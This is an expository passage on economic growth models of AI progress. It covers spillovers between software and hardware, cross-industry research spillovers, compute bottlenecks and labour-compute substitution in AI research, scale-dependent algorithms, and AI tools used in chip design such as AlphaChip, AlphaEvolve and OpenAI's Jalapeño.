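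An error in β therefore affects the results more when β is low. If hardware's β were 0.1 instead of 0.2, software would grow 37.5 percent a year instead of 22.2 percent. Lowering software's β by the same amount, from 1 to 0.9, would raise software's growth only to 25 percent. Estimates of β from research data are uncertain enough for this difference to matter.

Growth also rises steeply as the loop approaches the threshold. In the table, the two spillovers rise in proportion while everything else in the example stays the same.

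| Spillover into software | Spillover into hardware | Loop strength | Software growth | Hardware growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 22% | 61% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 93% | 167% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 400% | 650% |
| 0.64 | 0.32 | 1.02 | explosive | explosive |

Raising the spillover into software from 0 to 0.2, with half as much spillover into hardware, adds 12 points to software's growth, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds more than 300. A modest error in measuring spillovers would therefore matter little in the upper rows, but in the lower rows it could change the prediction from fast, steady growth to an explosion.

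The largest figures in the table are long-run rates that no real economy would be likely to reach. If spillovers are 0.6 and 0.3 and growth starts at 31 percent in software and 50 percent in hardware, it takes about 25 years to get halfway to the balanced rates. By then hardware would be more than 10^17 times better than at the start, and physical limits would presumably have slowed growth long before. Near the threshold, the model is more useful for judging whether growth is speeding up now than for predicting its long-run rate.

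The exponents could also change over time, so that growth speeds up only for a while. In one example from Cunningham and colleagues, an AI system relies on two algorithms that each use half of its compute. If researchers make one of them run on a tenth as much compute, the system's total use falls by 45 percent. Reducing that algorithm's use to zero would cut the total by only 50 percent. Further progress on it adds less and less to overall efficiency, and any feedback loop that depends on it weakens. A technology can also be close to its limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

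The equations also assume that spillovers arrive immediately, but a better chip must be designed, manufactured and installed before it can help software researchers. As in the one-sector model, these delays limit how fast growth can accelerate, and they rule out infinite technology unless they shrink towards zero. With spillovers of 0.5 in each direction, an extra improvement becomes 1.25 times as large after each trip around the loop. If each trip took four years, the formula in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* implies that the extra progress could grow by at most about 5.6 percent a year, however many researchers worked on it.

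## Spillovers between industries in earlier growth models

Economists had modeled research spillovers between industries for more than two decades before Davidson and colleagues applied such models to software and chips. They first asked whether a government can raise long-run growth by paying for more research, then why computers improve so much faster than buildings. More recently, they have asked how a country should divide its research budget between industries.

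### Two kinds of research that share knowledge

The first growth models with a research sector, from around 1990, predicted that a larger economy grows faster because it has more researchers. Jones proposed his 1995 model because the data contradicted this prediction. Since long-run growth in that model depends on population growth, a research subsidy makes a country richer but doesn't change its long-run growth rate.

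Several economists tried to avoid that conclusion by splitting research into two kinds, one that invents new products and one that improves existing ones. In their models, the number of products grows in proportion to the population, so each product keeps about the same number of researchers and its quality improves at a steady rate. A subsidy that puts more researchers on each product can then raise growth permanently.

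These models allowed little or no knowledge to pass between the two kinds of research. Li (2002), in *Growth and scale effects*, added the missing spillovers. With v for the number of products and q for their quality, Li's equations have the form

growth rate of v = researchers on new products / (v^a × q^b)

growth rate of q = researchers on quality / (v^c × q^d)

The exponents a and d are each sector's own diminishing returns. The exponents b and c measure how much harder research in one sector becomes as the other advances, after subtracting any help from shared knowledge. A negative b or c means that the other sector helps on balance, like the spillovers between software and hardware. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, steady growth requires

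n = a × g_v + b × g_q

n = c × g_v + d × g_q

Suppose n is 1 percent a year, a = 0.5, b = 0.25, c = 0.4 and d = 0.3. The only solution is growth of 1 percent in the number of products and 2 percent in quality. Because the division of researchers between the two sectors doesn't appear in the equations, a government could move half the quality researchers to inventing new products and both growth rates would eventually return to these values.

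Policy can change long-run growth only if the two equations are identical, which requires a = c and b = d. If a and c are both 0.5 and b and d are both 0.25, growth of 1 and 2 percent is still a solution, but so are 1.5 and 1 percent, and 0.5 and 3 percent. The division of researchers then determines which solution the economy reaches. Nothing in the theory makes either equality likely, but the earlier two-sector models assumed both.

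With k kinds of research, policy can affect long-run growth only if at least k such equalities hold, so the exception becomes rarer as k grows. Li gives the example of the computer, which improves through faster chips, larger memory and better screens.

Li's argument assumes a growing population. If the number of researchers is fixed, steady growth requires a different coincidence, in which spillovers exactly offset diminishing returns (a × d = b × c). This is the threshold case from the two-sector model, where the loop strength is exactly 1.

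Spillovers can also slow growth. In a one-sector model, growth explodes if past inventions help researchers strongly enough. Li (1999), in *Endogenous vs. Semi-endogenous Growth in a Two-R&D-Sector Model*, found that an economy with two sectors can still grow steadily under the same condition, because rising quality can make new products harder to invent. Li studied only paths on which growth is already constant, so the result doesn't establish that an economy starting off such a path would reach one.

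Li also questioned whether the strength of spillovers is fixed. Companies have to pay for training and laboratories before they can use other people's discoveries, so the strength of a spillover may depend on how much the companies expect to gain from it.

### Why computers improve faster than buildings

In *Accounting for Research and Productivity Growth Across Industries*, Ngai and Samaniego (2011) built a model in which industries differ in their research equations, their production methods and the demand for their products. They fitted it to US data and concluded that industries' productivity growth differs mainly because their returns to research activity diminish at different rates.

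"Diminishing returns" here means that each additional unit of research effort at a given time adds less than the one before. This corresponds to λ, not β, in the notation used for software and hardware.

They reached this conclusion by elimination. As Ngai and Samaniego (2009) explained in a discussion paper with the same title, industries' research doesn't differ enough in its use of capital to account for the differences in productivity growth. Differences in how much researchers benefit from past knowledge could account for them, but the model then wrongly predicted how much each industry spends on research. That left diminishing returns to research activity as the explanation, provided they had considered all the plausible candidates.

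Two earlier drafts, *Cross-industry productivity growth differences* (Ngai and Samaniego, 2007) and *Research and Productivity Growth Across Industries* (Ngai and Samaniego, 2008), instead gave the main role to "receptivity", the extent to which new knowledge builds on old. The 2008 draft added that differences in returns to research effort could not reproduce the observed range of productivity growth. Receptivity equals 1 − β, so the drafts attributed to β what the published paper attributes to λ. Long-run growth rates identify only the ratio λ / β, so separating the two required evidence on research spending.

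The 2008 draft has the most detail on computers. Ngai and Samaniego inferred productivity growth in 14 kinds of capital goods from their quality-adjusted prices between 1947 and 2000. They then calculated the receptivity each industry would need to grow at its observed rate, and the research subsidy that would be best for society. Here are the results for five of the 14 goods.

| Capital good | Productivity growth per year | Implied β | Best research subsidy |
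|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and office equipment | 20.5% | 0.04 | 77% |
| Communication equipment | 10.2% | 0.08 | 63% |
| Aircraft | 9.4% | 0.09 | 60% |
| Cars and trucks | 3.8% | 0.21 | 35% |
| Structures | 1.8% | 0.43 | 17% |

The β of 0.04 for computers would mean that progress in computing hardly makes further progress harder. But the model assumes that research inputs, a mix of people and capital, grow at the same rate in every industry, about 2.7 percent a year with the draft's parameters. Computer productivity grew at a continuous rate of 18.6 percent, so the implied returns to research (r) are 18.6 / 2.7, or about 7. If research inputs in computing had actually grown 10 percent a year, r would be only 1.9 and β would be 0.16. The low β could therefore partly reflect rapid growth in computer research that the model leaves out.

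The subsidies are large because most knowledge spills over to competitors. Only about 18 percent of patent citations within an industry are to the citing company's own patents. Companies therefore pay for research that mostly helps their rivals, and the loss to society is greatest where new research builds most on old. These subsidies depend on the receptivity explanation that Ngai and Samaniego later dropped, so they are more useful as an illustration of the reasoning than as a guide to policy.

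Patents in all 14 industries mostly cite other patents in their own industry. Ngai and Samaniego took this to mean that spillovers between industries are small, and left them out of their calculations.

### A network drawn from patent citations

Ernest Liu and Song Ma focus on those spillovers in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*. They use more than 36 million patents from over 40 patent authorities, sorted into 131 technology classes. If 20 percent of the citations in one class go to another, the link between them has a weight of 0.2. Part of the disagreement with Ngai and Samaniego may come from how finely each paper divides technology. A memory patent's citation of a processor patent stays within a broad computer industry but may cross between narrower classes.

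A few classes receive a large share of citations from across the network but seldom cite the classes at its edge. The most central classes are medical science, computing, and basic electric elements, which include semiconductors.

A citation doesn't prove that one invention helped another, so Liu and Ma tested whether knowledge flows from cited sectors to the sectors that cite them. If it does, and sector A cites sector B, then B's past patents should predict A's new ones, but not the reverse. If patenting in both sectors rose only because of something like a boom in demand for electronics, each sector's past patents would predict the other's new ones.

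The test covered 95 US sectors and controlled for each sector's own research spending. Past patents in the sectors that a sector cites predicted its new patents, with a coefficient of 0.61 (standard error 0.19). Past patents in the sectors that cite it had a coefficient of −0.11 (standard error 0.15), which is compatible with no effect but cannot exclude a small one.

Liu and Ma also used tax changes that made research cheaper in some states than in others, and so affected sectors differently depending on where they do their research. The extra patents predicted from these changes had an effect of similar size on downstream sectors (0.58, standard error 0.27). Across countries the effect was weaker, at 0.16. Trade links between industries were a poor substitute for citation links, since patents in a sector's suppliers had no statistically significant effect once the equation included citations.

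#### How to divide a research budget

In Liu and Ma's model, research in a sector benefits consumers directly by improving that sector's products, and indirectly because other sectors can build on it. Those sectors then help others, spreading the indirect benefit through the network. Under the model's main parameters, a planner counts each further round of spillovers 77 percent as much as the previous one, because the benefits arrive later. A planner who cared only about long-run growth would ignore consumers' current tastes and fund sectors in proportion to their centrality. The most central class would receive about ten times as much as the 20th most central.

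Companies have less reason to fund research in central sectors because they aren't paid for most of the help it gives other sectors. In a simple market model where companies ignore this help entirely, research funding depends only on consumer spending.

Countries that learn mainly from abroad also gain less from funding central sectors, because their own research produces less of the knowledge they use. About 70 percent of citations in US patents go to other US patents, so this matters less for the United States than for Germany or South Korea.

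According to the June 2024 draft, the United States would benefit as much from moving from its actual division of research in 2010 to the best one as from a permanent 8.04 percent rise in consumption. The equivalent figures are 5.64 percent for Japan, 5.60 percent for China and 4.09 percent for Germany. In the 2021 version, the estimated US gain from just reaching Japan's level of efficiency was more than 19.6 percent.

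The size of these gains depends on how much knowledge raises productivity, a parameter Liu and Ma chose to match other growth models. Doubling it would raise the US gain from 8 to almost 17 percent without changing which sectors deserve more money. The ranking of sectors also changes little under other discount rates or other ways of counting citations.

Semiconductors are the clearest case of underfunding that bears on AI. Liu and Ma estimate that the class containing them received about 45 percent less than its best share of US research, while communication technology received too much. The results hold when Liu and Ma rebuild the network using only Japanese patents that cite other Japanese patents. US funding should affect these citations much less, which suggests that well-funded sectors don't look central only because they produce more patents to cite. The figures use data from 2010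 to 2014, before the recent surge in spending on AI chips.

### Why these models do not explode

Liu and Ma assume that the weights on each sector's sources of knowledge add up to 1. If knowledge doubles in every sector, each scientist produces twice as many innovations, which is just enough to keep the larger stock growing at the same rate. A fixed number of scientists therefore produces steady exponential growth. This assumption also makes the largest eigenvalue in the eigenvalue test equal to 1.

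Their equation would prevent an explosion even without this assumption, because a sector's growth rate depends on the logarithm of its new innovations relative to its existing knowledge. If the weights added up to 1.2, growth could speed up forever, but knowledge would still be finite at every date. They chose this form because it lets them solve exactly for the best division of research, so it is useful for dividing a budget but not for judging whether growth might explode.

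In the 2008 model by Ngai and Samaniego, progress makes capital goods cheaper, and research uses capital. This feedback loop could cause explosive growth, but they consider only cases where it is too weak to do so, and they choose parameters to match the steady growth of the US economy.

Their parameters still put the loop surprisingly close to the threshold. One percent more capital speeds up research by 0.09 percent, β is 0.24 for capital goods as a group, and capital's own diminishing returns are 0.7. The loop strength is therefore 0.09 / (0.24 × 0.7), or about 0.54, which is about eleven times as strong as the same loop in the 2025 model by Davidson and colleagues, where β was 3.4. The lower β accounts for nearly all of the gap, and it again depends on the assumption that research inputs grow at the same modest rate in every industry.

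Davidson and colleagues drop the requirement that growth be steady and let AI do some of the research. Whether growth explodes then depends on the parameter values, whereas earlier models ruled out an explosion by requiring steady growth.

An economy can have AI and two-way spillovers without explosive growth. *Artificial Intelligence as Self-Learning Capital* (Gersbach, Komarov and von Maydell, 2022) models an economy with AI, applied research and final-goods sectors. AI improves as applied researchers use it, and applied research benefits from the knowledge of people who work in AI. Entrepreneurs move into AI first, followed by other highly skilled workers. Once AI can improve mainly through use, these workers leave for applied research, and the entrepreneurs follow.

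In Gersbach and colleagues' model, the economy ends in a steady state where AI keeps improving without anyone working on it. The spillover into applied research comes from people working in AI, so it stops when they leave. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, spillovers come from the level of each technology and continue regardless of who does the research. Gersbach and colleagues recommend subsidising AI early on and taxing it later, because workers would otherwise enter the sector too late and then stay too long.

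### Limits of the patent evidence

Patent citations are a limited measure of spillovers between software and hardware because they cover software poorly. The citation data that Ngai and Samaniego used in 2008 had no category for software, so where they needed a figure for it, they used the average of the other industries. Liu and Ma's network has a single class for computing that includes both computing machines and software methods, so it can miss spillovers between the two. When an AI company publishes a better training method as a paper or keeps it secret, there is no patent to cite.

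Citations also show the relative sizes of spillovers but not their absolute sizes. Suppose software patents cite hardware patents twice as often as hardware patents cite software patents. This would fit direct spillovers (φ) of 0.2 into software and 0.1 into hardware, but it would fit 0.6 and 0.3 equally well. In the earlier two-sector example, software's long-run growth is 22 percent a year with the first pair and 400 percent with the second. Liu and Ma face the same problem when they count total citations instead of shares. They have to choose a scale for the whole network, and they set its largest eigenvalue to 1.

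Their test on US sectors measures the average size of the effect of past patents on new patents across 95 sectors. The spillover from chips to algorithms could be much larger or smaller than that average. Patent counts are also a rough guide to the level of a technology, since a minor change to a circuit and a new way of making chips each count as one patent.

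## How better hardware speeds software research

In the two-sector model, a 1 percent rise in hardware quality speeds up software progress by φ_S percent. Better chips could have this effect by making compute cheaper, so that researchers can run more experiments and more AI systems that do research on the same budget. Some algorithms also give large gains only in large training runs, so they become worth using as compute gets cheaper.

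### Experiments and compute's share of research

AI companies use most of their research compute to find out what works. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that about $500 million of this paid for the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for test runs at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

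Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed similar spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 22.6 percent of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, whose estimated training cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

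Spending can also be used to estimate how much compute contributes to research. Suppose a laboratory spends $67 million on compute and $33 million on researchers. If the last dollar spent on compute produced more progress than the last dollar spent on salaries, the laboratory could make more progress on the same budget by moving money from salaries to compute. A laboratory that minimizes its costs has already made all such moves, so the last dollar produces the same progress in either use. One percent more compute costs $0.67 million and one percent more labour costs $0.33 million, so the extra compute adds about twice as much to research effort. If one percent more of both adds one percent to research effort, compute accounts for 0.67 percent, so its elasticity is 0.67. Cunningham and colleagues prove the general result that an input's share of spending equals its elasticity.

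Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, put compute's share between 59 and 75 percent and used two thirds as their central figure. Spending data that Epoch AI collected for 2025 show similar shares, with compute making up 59 percent of combined spending on research compute and staff at Anthropic, 75 percent at MiniMax and 72 percent at Z.ai. The staff figures include people who don't do research, and Anthropic's also includes other costs, so the true shares may be higher. Leaving out final training runs would lower the shares by a few points.

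With a share of two thirds, hardware growth of 37 percent a year adds 0.67 × 37 ≈ 25 percentage points to the annual growth of research effort. The direct spillover φ_S is then λ × 0.67, or 0.67 if λ is 1 and 0.33 if λ is 0.5. Both values are well above the 0.2 in the earlier example. If returns to research in software are about 1, better chips account for roughly 25 percentage points of the 110 percent annual growth in software efficiency.

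Higher spending adds more compute than better chips do. OpenAI's compute spending triples each year, a continuous growth rate of 110 percent. Hardware quality adds another 37 percentage points, about a quarter of the company's total growth in compute (37 / 147). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

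The cost-share argument depends on laboratories knowing what compute is worth to them. If they are wrong, the shares reflect only their beliefs about its value. The argument also holds only near the current mix of research labour and compute. If AI systems multiplied research labour a hundredfold while compute stayed fixed, compute's elasticity could be very different.

### Whether research labour can replace compute

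More researchers might make up for scarce compute by designing experiments better and choosing them more carefully, but testing ideas still requires compute. Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimizes costs raises its compute per researcher by σ percent. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is zero, research needs them in fixed proportions.

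The table shows how research effort changes when labour grows and compute stays fixed. Effort starts at 1, and compute's initial share is two thirds.

| Research labour | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 10 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| × 100 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 20 |
| × 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 10 | 174 |

With σ = 0.5, no amount of labour can raise effort above 1.5.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected headcounts, wages, training compute and the rental prices of the chips each company was probably using. Some wages come from financial statements, but many are from job postings and salary websites.

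Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies increased their compute per employee more than proportionally. This gives an estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and compute of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which means that the two are strong substitutes.

Researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest current training runs, so in a second version, Whitfill and Wu replace research compute with the number of such experiments a company can run, which is research compute divided by training compute. Training runs grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as expected if researchers cannot substitute for experiments. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not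 allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labor and experiments are used in fixed proportions.

Research compute is the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies that experiments and other research cost about nine times as much as final training runs. A constant error would not affect σ, because the estimates rely on changes over time within each company, but if the ratio has changed, both estimates could be wrong. The problem is worse for the second version, where a constant ratio means that the number of experiments a company can run never changes.

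The first result also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute. Another method lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold. The second version's estimate stays between −0.77 and 0.13 in all their checks, though the constant ratio may be part of the reason. If the first version were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed its estimate, but the estimate changed completely. This is evidence against the first version, but it does not establish the second. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

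The value of σ also determines how the spillover from hardware would change if AI made research labour abundant. If σ is 0.5, software can't accelerate without better chips, and a hundredfold rise in labour would make those chips matter more by raising compute's elasticity from 0.67 to almost 1. If σ is 2.58, the same rise would make them matter less by lowering the elasticity to about 0.11.

Better chips make an experiment of a given size cheaper, but this does not speed up research if experiments must be near the size of the largest training runs and developers use the chips to train larger models. Each experiment then has to grow too, so developers can afford only as many as before.

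### Would software research stall on fixed compute?

In the one-sector model of automated research, software progress accelerates on fixed compute whenever its returns to research, r, are above 1. Critics object that this model leaves out experiments. The number of AI researchers could grow, but they would have to test their ideas on the same chips.

Whitfill and Wu show that when experiments need compute, the condition for software to accelerate depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r must still be above 1. If σ is 1, r times labour's share of research must be above 1, so with a share of one third, r must be above 3. Ho and Whitfill point out that this correction would push all their estimates of r below the threshold. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and software accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible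 because human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

Tom Davidson replies that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed for a task, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on the same chips. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. Research effort then grows in proportion to software efficiency, as in the one-sector model, so software progress again accelerates when r is above 1.

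This reply works only if the same improvements help AI labour and experiments equally. AI labour uses compute to run trained models, while many experiments train new ones, and the efficiency of running and training models may improve at different speeds. If the same compute could support ten times as much AI labour but only twice as many experiments, research effort would only double when σ is zero. An explosion would then need fast enough progress in both kinds of efficiency.

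The reply also fails if experiments have to keep pace with the largest training runs. A better algorithm makes experiments and full training runs more efficient in the same proportion, so the number of experiments per training run doesn't change. A developer could avoid this by building models of the same capability with less compute and using the chips it saves for research.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

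Experiments also become cheaper by different amounts depending on their size, because some algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

They began with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time. After each change, they measured how much compute the network needed to reach the same prediction error. Each component they tested gave less than a twofold gain. A newer way of encoding the position of words, for example, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44. Together, these components and the Transformer design itself were 7.9 times as efficient as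 an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7. Adding published estimates for improvements they could not test brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, with up to about 20 million parameters for LSTMs and 29 million for Transformers. The avoidable part of the prediction error falls as a power of training compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. An LSTM therefore needs about 24 times as much compute to match the improvement a Transformer gets from 10 times as much (10 raised to the power 0.093 / 0.067). LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as Transformers to reach a high error level and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Improvements to Transformers since 2017 barely changed the exponent.

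Extending these curves to the compute of a notable model in 2023 accounts for much of the missing progress.

| Source of efficiency | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6× |
| All three together | about 3,360× |

The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a training run of 10^16 operations, total progress might be 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

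The extrapolation is very long, since the 2023 models used roughly 100,000 times as much compute as the largest experiments. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25 percent smaller or larger, the total would range from 485 to 35,860, even with the small-scale measurements held fixed. The switch to Transformers and the better use of data still account for most of the progress across that range. The evidence that gains depend on scale is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular total.

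#### Why software and compute don't simply multiply

If an algorithm saves a larger proportion of compute in larger training runs, some of the measured growth in software efficiency comes from buying more compute, but the formula for effective compute counts that growth as a result of software research.

The measured rate of efficiency growth also depends on which algorithm is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of "mixture of experts" Transformers, in which only part of the network works on each word. All of them use the same algorithm, but each has more training compute than the last. Their efficiency grows about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers, because their advantage over ordinary Transformers is assumed to stay at a factor of two.

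Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses an earlier version of these results to estimate what would have happened without the growth in compute. With training runs held at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have risen 155-fold between 2017 and 2025 instead of 21,400-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of that 155-fold gain comes from the Transformer. Later research also suggests that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with scale. Two papers report advantages of 7-fold and 20-fold in large training runs, so efficiency gains may depend on compute more than Gundlach and colleagues estimate.

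Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals compute times the smaller of software and compute. If software is at 300 and compute is at 100, capability is 100 × 100 = 10,000. Doubling software leaves capability unchanged, while doubling compute raises it to 40,000. If compute were fixed in this case, AI researchers could invent excellent algorithms, but nobody would have enough chips to use them.

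They offer another explanation for the historical pattern. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. They had little reason to look for ways to improve small training runs, and they could not have tested algorithms that needed more compute than anyone had. If compute were fixed, researchers might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Slow progress at small scale in the past doesn't rule this out, because the best-funded laboratories mostly weren't trying to improve small runs.

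Growing compute can also make algorithms easier to discover. Forethought points out that even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale, whereas in a small test the difference might look like a matter of tuning. Better hardware would therefore help researchers recognise good ideas as well as test more of them. This effect also makes it harder to predict how fast software would improve if compute stopped growing. Past progress would have been slower without more chips, but a software explosion that began with much more compute than today's could use algorithms that nobody can yet test.

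Davidson's reply depends on the size of a typical experiment. If most experiments are small, algorithmic progress reduces the compute they need much more slowly than it reduces the compute needed for the largest training runs. The supply of experiments could then hold back research even while AI labour was growing quickly.

### Experiments that could settle the dispute

Ho and Whitfill argue that more statistical work on existing data would add little, because the data are poor and the models extrapolate far beyond them. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves an algorithm. They also want to test how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If most do, small experiments could replace large ones, and a fixed supply of compute would limit research less. Further controlled tests would measure how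 much progress comes from better data instead of better algorithms. The main obstacle is that checking a method at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying both labour and compute, and replacing some of the people with AI agents to save money. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

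Doubling research labour may be too small a change to reveal σ. With compute's share at two thirds, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 20 percent if σ is 0.5, 26 percent if it is 1 and 30 percent if it is 2.58. A manager could hardly tell these gains apart, though a reported gain close to zero would suggest fixed proportions. A hundredfold increase in labour would raise effort to 1.5, 4.6 or 20 times its starting level, and a rough experiment could distinguish between these outcomes. AI agents are the only practical way to increase labour that much.

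METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recently had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People who had worked on the same problem estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found their first improvements cheaply but made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. This suggests that using cheaper compute to run agents for longer would do little to speed up this kind of research, at least until the agents improve. However, the results come from a single run on one task. The spending also covered both running the agents and running their experiments, so the test doesn't show which of the two was scarce.

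Laboratories are nevertheless giving AI researchers more compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the size of that share at any laboratory, and in September 2026 they still listed a randomized trial of labour and compute among the data they would like to have. Tadepalli, whose model appeared a month later, left limits on experiment compute to future research.

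## How better software speeds hardware research

The second spillover in the two-sector model, φ_H, runs from software to hardware. It would be positive if, for example, better AI models helped engineers finish chips sooner or fit more arithmetic onto them.

### How an AI chip comes to exist

| Step | What happens | What software can speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Engineers choose the computing units, memory and internal network | Comparing more options in simulation |
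| Logic design | Engineers write code that describes the circuits | Writing and simplifying the code |
| Verification | Engineers check that the circuits do what the specification requires | Writing tests and tracing failures |
| Layout | Engineers and design tools turn the code into logic gates and decide where everything goes | Searching for better arrangements |
| Manufacturing | A factory prints the layout onto silicon, layer by layer | Calculating the patterns to print |
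| Testing and production | Engineers test the first chips, fix faults and start volume production | Writing test programs |

Design ends with "tape-out", when engineers send the finished layout to the factory. Manufacturing depends on separate research at companies such as TSMC, which makes most AI chips, and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuit patterns. Every few years they introduce a new process that fits more transistors into the same area.

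OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, gives an idea of how long the steps take. Its engineers started writing the logic in February 2025, taped out in November and received the first chips in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. OpenAI planned to start using the chip by the end of 2026. Logic design, verification and layout therefore took nine of about 22 months. Even if AI had done that work instantly, the project would still have taken 13 months, making it only 1.7 times as fast.

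### AlphaChip and the dispute over it

Google's AlphaChip decides where a chip's large blocks go, which is one part of chip layout. Blocks that exchange a lot of data should be close together, because long wires waste power and slow signals. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to place blocks one at a time, rewarding it for short wires and little congestion. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those that took human experts months.

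Google has used AlphaChip to help design at least three generations of its AI chips, called TPUs. According to Google DeepMind's figures from 2024, AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks in TPU v5e, 15 in v5p and 25 in Trillium. The wires were 3.2, 4.5 and 6.2 percent shorter, respectively, than in layouts by Google's own engineers.

Other researchers questioned whether AlphaChip was better than existing automated methods. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, rebuilt the parts of AlphaChip Google had not released and tested the method on publicly available designs. A commercial tool from Cadence generally gave better layouts than AlphaChip. Simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help, also gave better layouts in most cases. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at Synopsys, argued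 that the original paper left out data others would need to check its claims.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng and colleagues had not pre-trained the network on earlier chips, although learning from experience was the method's main advantage. They added that the test used far less computing power than the original, stopped training too early and relied on designs unlike modern chips, and they pointed out that Synopsys sells competing software. The critics had a good answer on pre-training, because Google had stated in its public code repository that training from scratch gave results comparable to the published ones. *Nature*, which published the original paper, warned readers in 2023 that it was looking into the claims, and in 2024 it published an addendum by the paper's authors.

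Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that it works, but outsiders cannot compare it with the best alternatives on Google's own designs. If simulated annealing would have done as well, AlphaChip added little to hardware progress. AlphaChip is also a small, specialised network, so the software efficiency gains that economists measure for language models have little to do with how well it works.

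### Better chips and better code

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests them automatically and builds on the best. Google's engineers gave it the code for an arithmetic circuit they had already heavily optimised. AlphaEvolve found some unnecessary bits, and Google included the simpler circuit in an upcoming TPU. This is a direct but small example of AI software improving a chip. Novikov and colleagues note in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that Google's ordinary design tools also caught the redundancy at a later step.

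AlphaEvolve had more effect on code for existing chips. It made one routine used to train Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent. The chips did not change, so this gain counts as software efficiency (S), not hardware quality (H).

Several of the most striking results from OpenAI's Jalapeño chip are also software gains. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's models rewrote a routine for the chip, raising its speed from 0.31 to 88.94 percent of the chip's theoretical limit in about 40 hours. This 287-fold gain is so large because the first version barely used the chip, and later versions can be at most 12 percent faster. A comparison with expert work is more informative. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI-written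 code for selected parts of a language model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts.

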